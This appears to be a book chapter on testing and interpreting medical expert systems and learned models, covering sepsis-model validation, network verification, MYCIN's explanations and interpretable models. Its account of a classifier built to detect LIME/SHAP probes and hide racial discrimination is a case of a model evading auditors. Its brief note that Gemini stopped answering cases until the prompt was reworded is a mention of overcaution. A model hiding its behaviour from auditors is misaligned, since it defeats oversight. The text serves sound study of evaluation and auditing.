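The rule also shows how little reliability anyone can demonstrate just by running a program. An often-quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and demonstrating that would take three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They show that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and watches it run for t hours without failure, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. In their data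 from a command and control system, increasing testing time nearly twelvefold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

Most learned models don't need to be nearly that reliable, and for them, meeting two conditions matters more than running a long test. First, the trials have to be independent. A model that scores a hospital patient every 15 minutes produces 3,000 scores from about 31 days of care, but those scores aren't independent, because a model that misjudges a patient once will probably misjudge that patient many times. Second, future cases have to come from the same source as the test cases. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

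### A sepsis model in other hospitals

In sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

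Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Some of the gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise.

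*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of distribution shift because it applied one definition of sepsis to 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The original, fixed-weight model had an AUROC of 0.84 at the best site and 0.65 at the worst, so testing it only at the best site would not have shown how much worse it did elsewhere. TechTarget reported that Northwell Health researchers who pooled outside studies of Epic's tools also found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model.

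Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past records before using it. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the second did better at every site. The table gives the second version's results, with the alert threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
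|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that a hospital cannot use one set elsewhere. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases.

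The rate of sepsis also affects how often an alert is right. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's, because sepsis was much rarer there. At MetroHealth the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis and 4% of those without. If it had performed equally well on a population with Oregon's rate of sepsis, the share of correct alerts would have been

(0.6 × 0.064)/(0.6 × 0.064 + 0.04 × 0.936) = 0.51,

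instead of 20%. The model would be no better at telling patients apart, but its alerts would be right more than twice as often.

These figures count each patient once, although the model scores patients every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted each high score separately, sepsis followed only 2% to 4% of them within four hours. A clinician would have to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one true case. Local adjustment improved the model a great deal, but as of August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

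### Learning from the doctors' behaviour

The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as one of its predictors. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the orders do predict sepsis, but an alert that relies on them gives doctors information they already have. Of the 843 sepsis patients whom the model flagged in the 2021 study, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time.

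Kamran and colleagues tested a sepsis prediction model on 77,582 patients, as 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* describes. The model's AUROC was 0.62 when they counted every score from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only scores from before the first sign of treatment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside results.

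An ordinary test on patients held back from training would not reveal this problem, because their records contain the same antibiotic orders. The tester has to suspect a particular cue and remove it. Wong and colleagues did this for the second version by discarding scores produced after the first order for antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site, so the new version depends much less on what doctors have already noticed. Another model, trained on hospital records, picked up a similar cue. It linked asthma to a lower risk of dying of pneumonia because hospitals treated patients with asthma more intensively.

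### Inputs chosen to cause a failure

The 3/n rule assumes that nobody is choosing cases to make the program fail. For example, an attacker can often change an image classifier's answer by altering a picture so slightly that a person would barely see the difference.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements on networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their input. The networks sort small colour photographs into ten kinds of object. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, and a hypothetical attacker may change every number by up to 8. For each of 10,000 test photographs, a program tried either to prove that no such change could produce a wrong answer or to find one that did.

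One network classified 57.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but the program could prove the network's answer safe for only 35.5% and ran out of time on another 1.3%. For about 20% of the photographs, or roughly 2,000, the network classified the original correctly but misclassified at least one nearly identical copy. Another network of the same design classified 83.5% correctly, and its answer was provably safe against changes of at most 2 for 66.0%.

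Three thousand correct answers on ordinary photographs would show little about how a system performs when somebody is trying to fool it. Networks built to resist such attempts also get fewer of these photographs right than ordinary networks, which get over 95% right. People can manipulate rules too, by staying just below a cut-off they know, but anyone reading the rule can see where the cut-off is.

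### Fluent wrong answers

A language model can state something false in the same fluent prose it uses for the truth. Part of the reason is how people score these models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points, and admitting ignorance is worth nothing. If a wrong answer cost a point, the same guess would be worth

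0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8,

and silence would be the better choice. Training that rewards high scores on the first kind of test therefore encourages guessing.

HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarises a study in which Arya Rao and colleagues tested 21 language models on 29 standard medical cases during 2025. The models received each case in stages, and medical students scored the answers against a standard medical manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. With complete information, the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that they failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time.

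Doctors need that list early, when they are deciding which tests to order. The second figure probably depends heavily on the scoring, because a list can be wrong in many more ways than a single answer. The study measured whether the models' answers were right but not how confident they sounded. Still, they would have been over 90% accurate on a test that used only complete cases, and a doctor using one of the models at the start of a case would have been badly misled.

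### When a case is unfamiliar

A rule base may have no rule for an unfamiliar case and give no conclusion, which alerts the user. It may also, without warning the user, fall back on a default, such as "no thyroid disorder" in the ripple-down rules, or apply a rule that should not apply, as MYCIN did when it accepted amniotic fluid from a male patient.

A learned model nearly always gives an answer, because its formula works on any numbers. Suppose, for example, that a model estimates the risk of a blood infection from the patient's temperature, T, in degrees Celsius. It calculates the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of infection, as

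−3 + 1.5 × (T − 37).

The model gives a probability of infection of 5% at 37°C, 50% at 39°C and 95% at 41°C. If a nurse enters 98.6, a normal temperature in Fahrenheit, the log-odds become 89.4 and the probability rounds to 100%. The model therefore makes its most confident prediction for the input least like its training data. A rule that flags infection above 38.5°C would make the same mistake, but without giving a falsely precise probability.

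*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (Compton, Preston and colleagues, 1996) describes a ripple-down rules program that flags cases unlike those it has already handled. For each path through the rules, the program stores the values it has seen for every item of data, or the lowest and highest values if the item is numeric. If a new case has any value outside that record, the program still gives its conclusion but warns the expert to check it. For example, a temperature of 98.6 would trigger a warning if all the earlier cases recorded body temperature in Celsius. If the expert accepts the conclusion, the program adds the new value to the record. Otherwise the expert writes a new rule, whose record starts with that case.

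In a test on 21,822 thyroid cases, the program started with no rules. A simulated expert, itself a set of learned rules, corrected the program only when the program gave a warning. The program reached a wrong conclusion in 2.8% of cases and gave a warning in 86% of those, so only 0.4% of all cases contained an unnoticed error. It also gave needless warnings in about 15% of all cases. About one warning in seven was justified, and the expert had to check 17% or 18% of the cases. Checking the same number of cases at random would have caught only 17% or 18% of the errors.

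The program did worse on board games, missing 19% of the errors on chess endgames and 28% on noughts and crosses, where the meaning of one square depends on the others. Because it checks each item separately, it also missed thyroid patients with several slightly abnormal results, each within the range already recorded. Compton and colleagues considered recording pairs of values as well, but expected this to cause more false alarms.

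The thyroid test was favourable because the cases came from a period when the pattern of patients was stable, and the "correct" diagnoses were those of the older program, GARVAN-ES1, which is more consistent than any group of doctors. But in an earlier study with a human expert, the program warned about every error, though it also gave needless warnings on about 40% of cases.

Learned models can do something similar by abstaining, which means passing a case to a person. The simplest method uses the model's own confidence. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a referral, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above 90%, because below that the expected harm of answering is greater than the harm of referring. This works only if the probabilities are realistic. The model would still answer in the case of the Fahrenheit patient, because its confidence there was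 100%.

The other method measures how novel a new case is, for example by its distance from the nearest training case, and refers cases that are too novel. This would catch the Fahrenheit patient, but not an altered photograph that is almost identical to a familiar one, or a patient with a rare disease whose data look ordinary. A system could use both checks, but it would then refer more cases.

Epic's second sepsis model has a simple form of abstention. The company recommends ignoring its scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because those early scores varied too much. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis patients, depending on the site, met the criteria for sepsis before they had a usable score, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the results. At Michigan the proportion was 30%, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only

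0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

of all sepsis patients. Any accuracy figure for a system that abstains needs the share of cases it declined beside it.

### DXplain against two language models

*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025), by Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, compared an expert system with two language models on the same patients. The expert system was DXplain, one of the four diagnostic programs in the 1994 comparison, and the language models were OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5. DXplain has profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and over 6,100 findings, and it ranks the diseases that best explain the findings a user enters.

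A comparison of the expert system DXplain with language models used 36 difficult cases from real patients at three academic medical centres. As far as the team could tell, nobody had published the cases, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so three doctors marked the findings in each case, and two team members who did not know the diagnoses entered every finding that at least two of the doctors had marked. The team gave the language models the text of each case and asked for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood.

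| Correct diagnosis, out of 36 cases | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 25, without laboratory results | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| In the top 25, with laboratory results | 26 | 23 | 21 |
| In the top 5, with laboratory results | 14 | 13 | 8 |

DXplain scored highest in every row, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With laboratory results, it listed only three more correct diagnoses than ChatGPT-4. The programs also did not all fail on the same patients. Across all versions of the test, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 27 of the 36 cases, and at least one of the language models listed it in six of the other nine. Together the three programs found the correct diagnosis in 33 cases, but a doctor would have had to read up to 75 suggestions per case.

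The design favoured DXplain in some respects. Feldman and colleagues work at the laboratory that develops it, the program's knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses, and doctors had already picked out the findings. An earlier test by Rutledge also shows how unstable such scores are. Given the same 36 cases, ChatGPT-4 included the correct diagnosis among its first six suggestions 61% of the time. Feldman and colleagues found it among the first five only 36% of the time. One extra place on the list is unlikely to explain a gap of nine cases, which is three times DXplain's lead. The wording of the request may matter, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

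Gemini also stopped answering halfway through its cases, with a message that it was only a language model, and resumed when the team reworded the prompt. This was a kind of abstention, but the cases were no easier after the rewording.

When DXplain failed, the team could often find out why. Its profile of one blood disorder, cryoglobulinemia, lacked a finding that the patient had. In another case, it counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against a torn aorta. Editing the entries can correct both errors. Some other failures, such as those involving rare diseases in patients with only vague signs like fever and anaemia, could not be fixed this way.

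These language models date from early 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Rao and colleagues' newer study tested only language models, on different cases, so it cannot show whether DXplain would still lead.

### What a proof can establish

A test checks individual cases, but a program can sometimes prove something about every input in a region, even though the region contains infinitely many. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0.4 and 0.6. Its two hidden units are ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

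a = max(0, x − y)

b = max(0, y − x)

output = 1 − a − b.

Suppose an engineer needs to know that the output never falls below 0.7. The difference x − y is between −0.2 and 0.2, so a and b are each at most 0.2. The output is therefore at least 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, which does not prove the property. The true minimum is higher, because a and b cannot both be 0.2 at once. The program can find a better bound by splitting the region in two. Where x is at least y, b is zero and the output is at least 0.8. Where x is less than y, a is zero and the output is also at least 0.8. The two halves cover the whole region, so the property holds for every input in it.

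Each ReLU may need such a split, so n ReLUs produce up to 2ⁿ cases, just as n yes/no conditions gave ONCOCIN's rule checker 2ⁿ rows. Practical tools calculate rough limits first and split only where those limits are too loose.

The best-known early result came in 2017 from Reluplex, a program by Guy Katz and colleagues. They applied it to 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the distance, direction and speed of two aircraft. One property they checked was that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. Reluplex proved several such properties, but some checks took hours and others never finished.

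In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 checks on these networks, with an average time limit of under two minutes per check. They proved the property in 139 cases and found an input that violates it in the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. It settled 38 of 60 in a set that the organisers had weighted towards hard checks.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. Some networks with tens of millions of parameters have only two inputs, which leaves a small region to search. The image classifiers that use the transformer design, as language models do, have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and the checks allowed each colour value to change by only 1 out of 255. Language models are far larger. There is also no obvious way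 to express "this statement is true" as a limit on a network's output numbers, so a faster tool alone would not prove that a language model is truthful.

The proving programs can have bugs as well. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had none among the 3,108 checks it settled, so by the 3/n rule its error rate would be below 0.1%. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8.

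That figure is too favourable, because the checks were not independent. More than a third of them came from a single set of problems about classifying sentences. The organisers also do not know the right answer to most checks. They usually discover that a claimed proof is wrong only when another tool finds a counterexample, so they would not count an error that every tool missed.

Even a correct proof has limits because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, it applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, while the product runs in the real world. Many tools for verifying neural networks reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, and the competition's 2026 rules had to specify how to treat counterexamples that depend on the rounding. A proof about the collision networks also assumes that the sensors report the correct distance and speed.

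The proofs cover only small regions around particular test photographs. The 35.5% figure is a proportion of 10,000 such photographs, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. It applies to new photographs only if they come from the same source as the test photographs.

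## What can be understood by reading a rule base or a learned model

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system reaches its outputs. A proof that a network's answer stays the same under every small change to a photograph does not explain how the network reached that answer. People use the word "interpretability" for at least three properties: a system may have parts that a person can read, such as rules; it may let a person trace how it reached a particular decision; or it may contain the reasons that make the decision a good one. MYCIN had readable rules and could trace its decisions step by step, but it contained almost none of the reasons behind its rules.

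### Asking MYCIN why

In a survey mentioned in *Explanation as a Topic*, a chapter of the MYCIN team's book, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a consultation program.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) includes a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician types WHY instead of answering, and MYCIN prints RULE037. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism does not keep a violet stain, is rod-shaped, and can live with or without oxygen. If the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, the rule supports the conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae family, with a certainty factor of 0.8.

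When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN explains that it needs the family to identify the organism. It is using RULE003, which gives a certainty of 0.9 to members of the family that match the organism's known properties. The physician then types HOW, followed by the number of the condition about oxygen. MYCIN answers that RULE027 gave a certainty of 0.8 that the organism can live with or without oxygen and 0.2 that it cannot tolerate oxygen. When the physician asks HOW about the stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

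MYCIN can do this because it keeps a record called the history tree. Each goal is a node that stores whether MYCIN asked the user or tried rules, which rules succeeded, and the condition at which each of the others failed. MYCIN answers WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. The stored failures also let a user ask afterwards why MYCIN did not reach some conclusion. The team composed every rule from about 60 building blocks that had English templates, so MYCIN could put a new rule into English without anyone writing an explanation for it.

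MYCIN's explanations match the program's behaviour because it prints the rules that the engine used. Their weakness is that they don't explain why those rules hold.

### Reasons that the rules leave out

One of MYCIN's rules is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. William Clancey found the rule puzzling soon after he joined the project, and in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) he recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about why it was so hard to understand. He ran into the same problem again when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules.

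Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, gives the reasoning missing from MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, and people do not want black teeth. MYCIN could avoid the drug without this explanation, but a physician needs it to know when to break the rule. If a child may die of an infection that only tetracycline will treat, stained teeth are the lesser harm.

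Wallis and Shortliffe give another example from MYCIN, a rule for using the drug carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside. The rule does not mention that the two drugs reinforce each other against *Pseudomonas*. A physician who did not know this might drop one of them to simplify the treatment.

Clancey also found that the order of a rule's conditions carried meaning. RULE535 gives weak support to two bacteria in a patient with bacterial meningitis who is over 17 and an alcoholic. MYCIN drops a rule at the first condition that fails, so the age condition stops it from asking whether a toddler drinks. Swapping the last two conditions would leave the rule's conclusions unchanged, but MYCIN would then ask about a toddler's drinking. Nothing in the rule marks the age condition as a filter, so a student might well take being over 17 as evidence for the bacteria.

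The earlier conditions of such rules follow a plan that the rules do not state. MYCIN determines whether there is an infection, then whether it is meningitis, then whether it is bacterial, and only then which bacteria to treat. A teacher would explain this plan to a student, but MYCIN cannot, because the plan exists only as the order of conditions in many separate rules. Some of MYCIN's questions follow no plan, because it tries the rules for a goal in numerical order. It may ask about alcohol before steroids only because RULE535 has a lower number than RULE543.

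Clancey and colleagues rebuilt the rule base as NEOMYCIN, which stored the strategy and the classification of diseases separately from the medical rules. They needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the old rules were for. Some of the reasons may never have been put into words. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often could not, or answered so slowly that they were plainly making up a reason on the spot.

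A satisfying explanation for a rule can also be false. Medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but the rule still works. By 1993 Clancey regarded a rule's justification as a record of why the author wrote the rule, and thought this record could help later authors improve the rule but did not prove it correct.

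### A program that kept its reasons

Two years before Clancey's article, William Swartout of MIT had tried to store the reasons from the start. His *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) describes work on an adviser for digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. The original adviser could translate its own code into English, showing for instance that it had set the "factor of reduction" for raised calcium to 0.75, but it could not explain why a patient with raised calcium needs less of the drug. The programmer had known the reason, but the code worked without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why baking powder is in the recipe.

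XPLAIN, his replacement, generated the adviser from two stores of knowledge. The first was a causal model, which recorded that digitalis, raised calcium and low potassium all make other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting the heartbeat, and that this can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that can kill. The second was a set of general principles for treatment. Under one of them, the program should check for any finding that causes the same danger as the drug, and reduce the dose if it is present.

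XPLAIN searched the model for findings that fitted this principle, wrote a check for each, and recorded the principle and facts behind it. When the finished adviser asked for a patient's potassium level and the user typed "why?", it explained the whole chain of reasoning, from potassium through the heartbeat to the reduced dose. When the user asked the same about calcium, it gave a shorter explanation and pointed out the similarity to the potassium case.

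This solves the tetracycline problem for a small program. XPLAIN rebuilt major portions of one adviser and covered three of the conditions that make digitalis more dangerous. Its explanations stop at the facts in its causal model, which also have to come from experts, so a project that already struggled to obtain rules would have had to obtain the causes behind them as well.

Size also makes a rule base hard to understand. At one minute per rule, a new engineer would need about 103 hours, or 13 working days, to read XCON's 6,200 rules. In that time, colleagues would have changed about 150 of them. Reading the rules one at a time would not show how they override one another, so engineers could read every rule and trace any single order through XCON and still be unable to predict the effect of an edit.

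### Learned models small enough to read

Some learned models are far easier to read than XCON. Three common kinds of readable models are rule lists, scoring systems and additive models.

A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first match decides. CORELS, a program from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, searches for the best short list for a given set of data and can prove that no better one exists under its scoring. From criminal records in Broward County, Florida, it learned to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years:

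1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can apply this list by hand, and anyone can object to it, for example because it treats young men differently from young women.

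A scoring system adds small whole numbers. Hospital neurologists use 2HELPS2B to estimate the risk of a seizure from a recording of brain activity. One pattern in the recording scores two points, four others score one each, and a past seizure scores one. The risk is

1/(1 + e^(3 − score)),

which gives 5% for no points, 12% for one, 27% for two and 50% for three. The name lists the items, so a doctor can do the sum from memory.

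An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each feature. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), used such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia. The model adds up a score for each feature on the scale of log-odds. A baseline risk of 10% is −2.20. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else about the patient is average, the total is

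−2.20 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85,

which is a risk of 30%. The model can also include pairs of features. For example, cancer raises the risk most in the youngest adults, while without cancer the risk rises with age. A reader can examine each curve as a line on a graph and each pair as a coloured map.

### The asthma rule

The model that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying of pneumonia came from a 1990s project led from the University of Pittsburgh. The project was meant to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs less than hospital care and is safer for low-risk patients.

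*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compares eight kinds of model using data on 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. Clinical experts chose 46 findings from more than 250. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One model was a neural network with about 600 weights, and another learned if-then rules.

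In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Rich Caruana, who trained the neural network, recalls that the rule learner produced the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The project's doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia at once, often directly to intensive care. Asthmatics also watch their breathing and probably seek help sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

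A program that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied patients the treatment that produced it. Testing on the 4,352 held-back patients could not reveal the danger, because they had received the same care and showed the same pattern. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) had noted the underlying problem. Every patient in the database was in hospital, so using any model trained on it to decide whom to send home meant assuming that patients who did well in hospital would do no worse at home. That assumption was badly wrong for asthmatics.

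The team decided against using the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression, a weighted sum of the findings. The regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anybody could see the weight and change its sign. The team could have repaired the network for asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they had no way to find out what else it had learned. If hospitals also treated pregnant women with special care, the network might have recommended sending them home.

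Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model of 56 terms to data from the same patients. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with two others that nobody had noticed in the 1990s: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. They suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, did better because they received early and aggressive care, but they did not confirm this. The readable rules of the 1990s had therefore exposed only one of at least four suspicious patterns. Caruana thinks the neural network had learned the others too, but nobody looked inside it to check.

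The readable model also exposed a quirk in the records. Its curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data had no patients recorded in that range. The database stored every normal or missing value as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

Caruana argues that deleting the asthma column does not solve the problem, presumably because other findings, such as wheezing, partly stand in for asthma. He prefers to keep asthma in the model and edit its term. But the records contain no asthmatics whom doctors sent home, so the new value has to come from a doctor's opinion, as MYCIN's certainty factors did. Whether the term needs correcting depends on how the model is used, and an insurer forecasting deaths under normal care should leave it unchanged.

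Reading the rule exposed the error because the rule contradicted something every doctor knew. Probably no one at the same meeting would have questioned a false pattern that agreed with medical opinion.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin generalized from cases like this in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, arguing mainly against separate explanations for models that nobody can read. If such an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user does not know which those are.

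She also argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula, which American courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. The four-line rule list from Broward County was about as accurate. The secrecy also makes it hard for a prisoner to discover that a clerk's typing mistake has raised his score.

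She expects readable models to exist because many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and where there are many, at least one is likely to be simple. The pneumonia study is consistent with this. Cooper and colleagues had each model select the patients most likely to survive, at levels from 10% to 60% of all patients, and counted how many of those selected died. At every level the eight models were within one percentage point of each other, although most of them ranged from 10 to about 600 parameters. The study would have needed at least 27,000 cases, and typically several hundred thousand, to distinguish logistic regression from the others.

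Caruana and colleagues report AUROC figures for the same patients and for a larger task, predicting who will return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

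The additive model with pairs came first on one task and a very close second to boosted trees on the other. An older comparison, *Using Data-Driven Rules to Predict Mortality in Severe Community Acquired Pneumonia* (Wu, Rosenfeld and Clermont, 2014), also found that short learned rules predicted deaths better than the other machine-learning models tested.

All of these results come from tables whose columns already mean something to a doctor or a court. Experts chose the 46 pneumonia findings before any program used them, and that choice contributed much to the results. Rudin's argument is much weaker for photographs, sound and free text, where no readable model comes close to the accuracy of a large neural network.

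A readable kind of model can also grow too large to read. The model for hospital returns has 4,456 terms, which would take about 74 hours to examine at a minute each. One patient's prediction is still easy to trace, because the program can sort the terms by how much each adds to that patient's risk. For one patient, the top six were all drugs, mostly for cancer and its side effects, and together they multiplied the predicted odds of returning by about 4.7. The drugs were signs of a cancer responding badly to treatment, not causes of the return, and Caruana and colleagues warn against treating the model's curves as causes.

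### What people do with a readable model

Experiments give little support for the idea that people make better decisions with a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked about 3,800 people in a series of experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The model used either two features or eight. Some people saw its weights, while others saw only its prediction.

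People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow the model more closely when that would have helped. When the model made a large mistake on an odd apartment, such as a one-bedroom with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights were worse at correcting it. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment.

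Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a related effect in 2021. Explaining a program's individual answers made people more likely to accept them, whether or not they were right.

Members of the public judging apartments differ from doctors who have months to inspect a model, and the asthma rule was found in a project meeting rather than at a bedside. The evidence suggests that readability helps people who check a model before it is used much more than it helps people who use its answers in a hurry.

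### Explaining a network from the outside

Most explanations of large neural networks come from a second program, run after the network has answered. One popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the network's answers to them, and fits a small readable model to the results. Another method uses Shapley values, from game theory, to divide the credit for an answer among the features. Each feature's share is the average change it makes to the answer when the features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

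Two models can have the same Shapley values for a patient but respond differently when the patient's condition changes. Suppose one model raises an alarm if a patient has low blood pressure or fast breathing, and another does so only if the patient has both. A patient with both signs sets off both alarms. In the first model, whichever sign is counted first adds the whole alarm, and in the second, whichever is counted last does. Averaged over the two orders, each sign gets a half in both models. But if a nurse corrects only the blood pressure, the first alarm continues and the second stops.

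An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually did, and researchers have found several ways for explanations to fail. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, which erased what it had learned, but some methods still highlighted much the same parts. Those highlights looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects in the picture.

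Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that decided real cases by race but switched to a harmless rule when it detected the altered copies that LIME and SHAP use to test a model. The explanations then often named the harmless feature. A company could hide discrimination in the same way, so such an explanation is poor evidence in an audit unless the auditor can also examine the model.

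### Tracing what happens inside

Researchers can examine a network's internal activity instead of altering its inputs. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to re-express the activity as features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic mapped how features influence one another as the model produces an answer.

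*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and contributed to the answer, Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, and the answer changed to Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a highlighted picture, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the predicted effect.

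In another test, the researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model chose visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not mention it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead chose loss of appetite, which fits a liver or gallbladder problem. This resembles a WHY answer from MYCIN, in which a suspected disease leads to the next question. But MYCIN could answer instantly for any question, while the researchers needed hours to analyze a short prompt.

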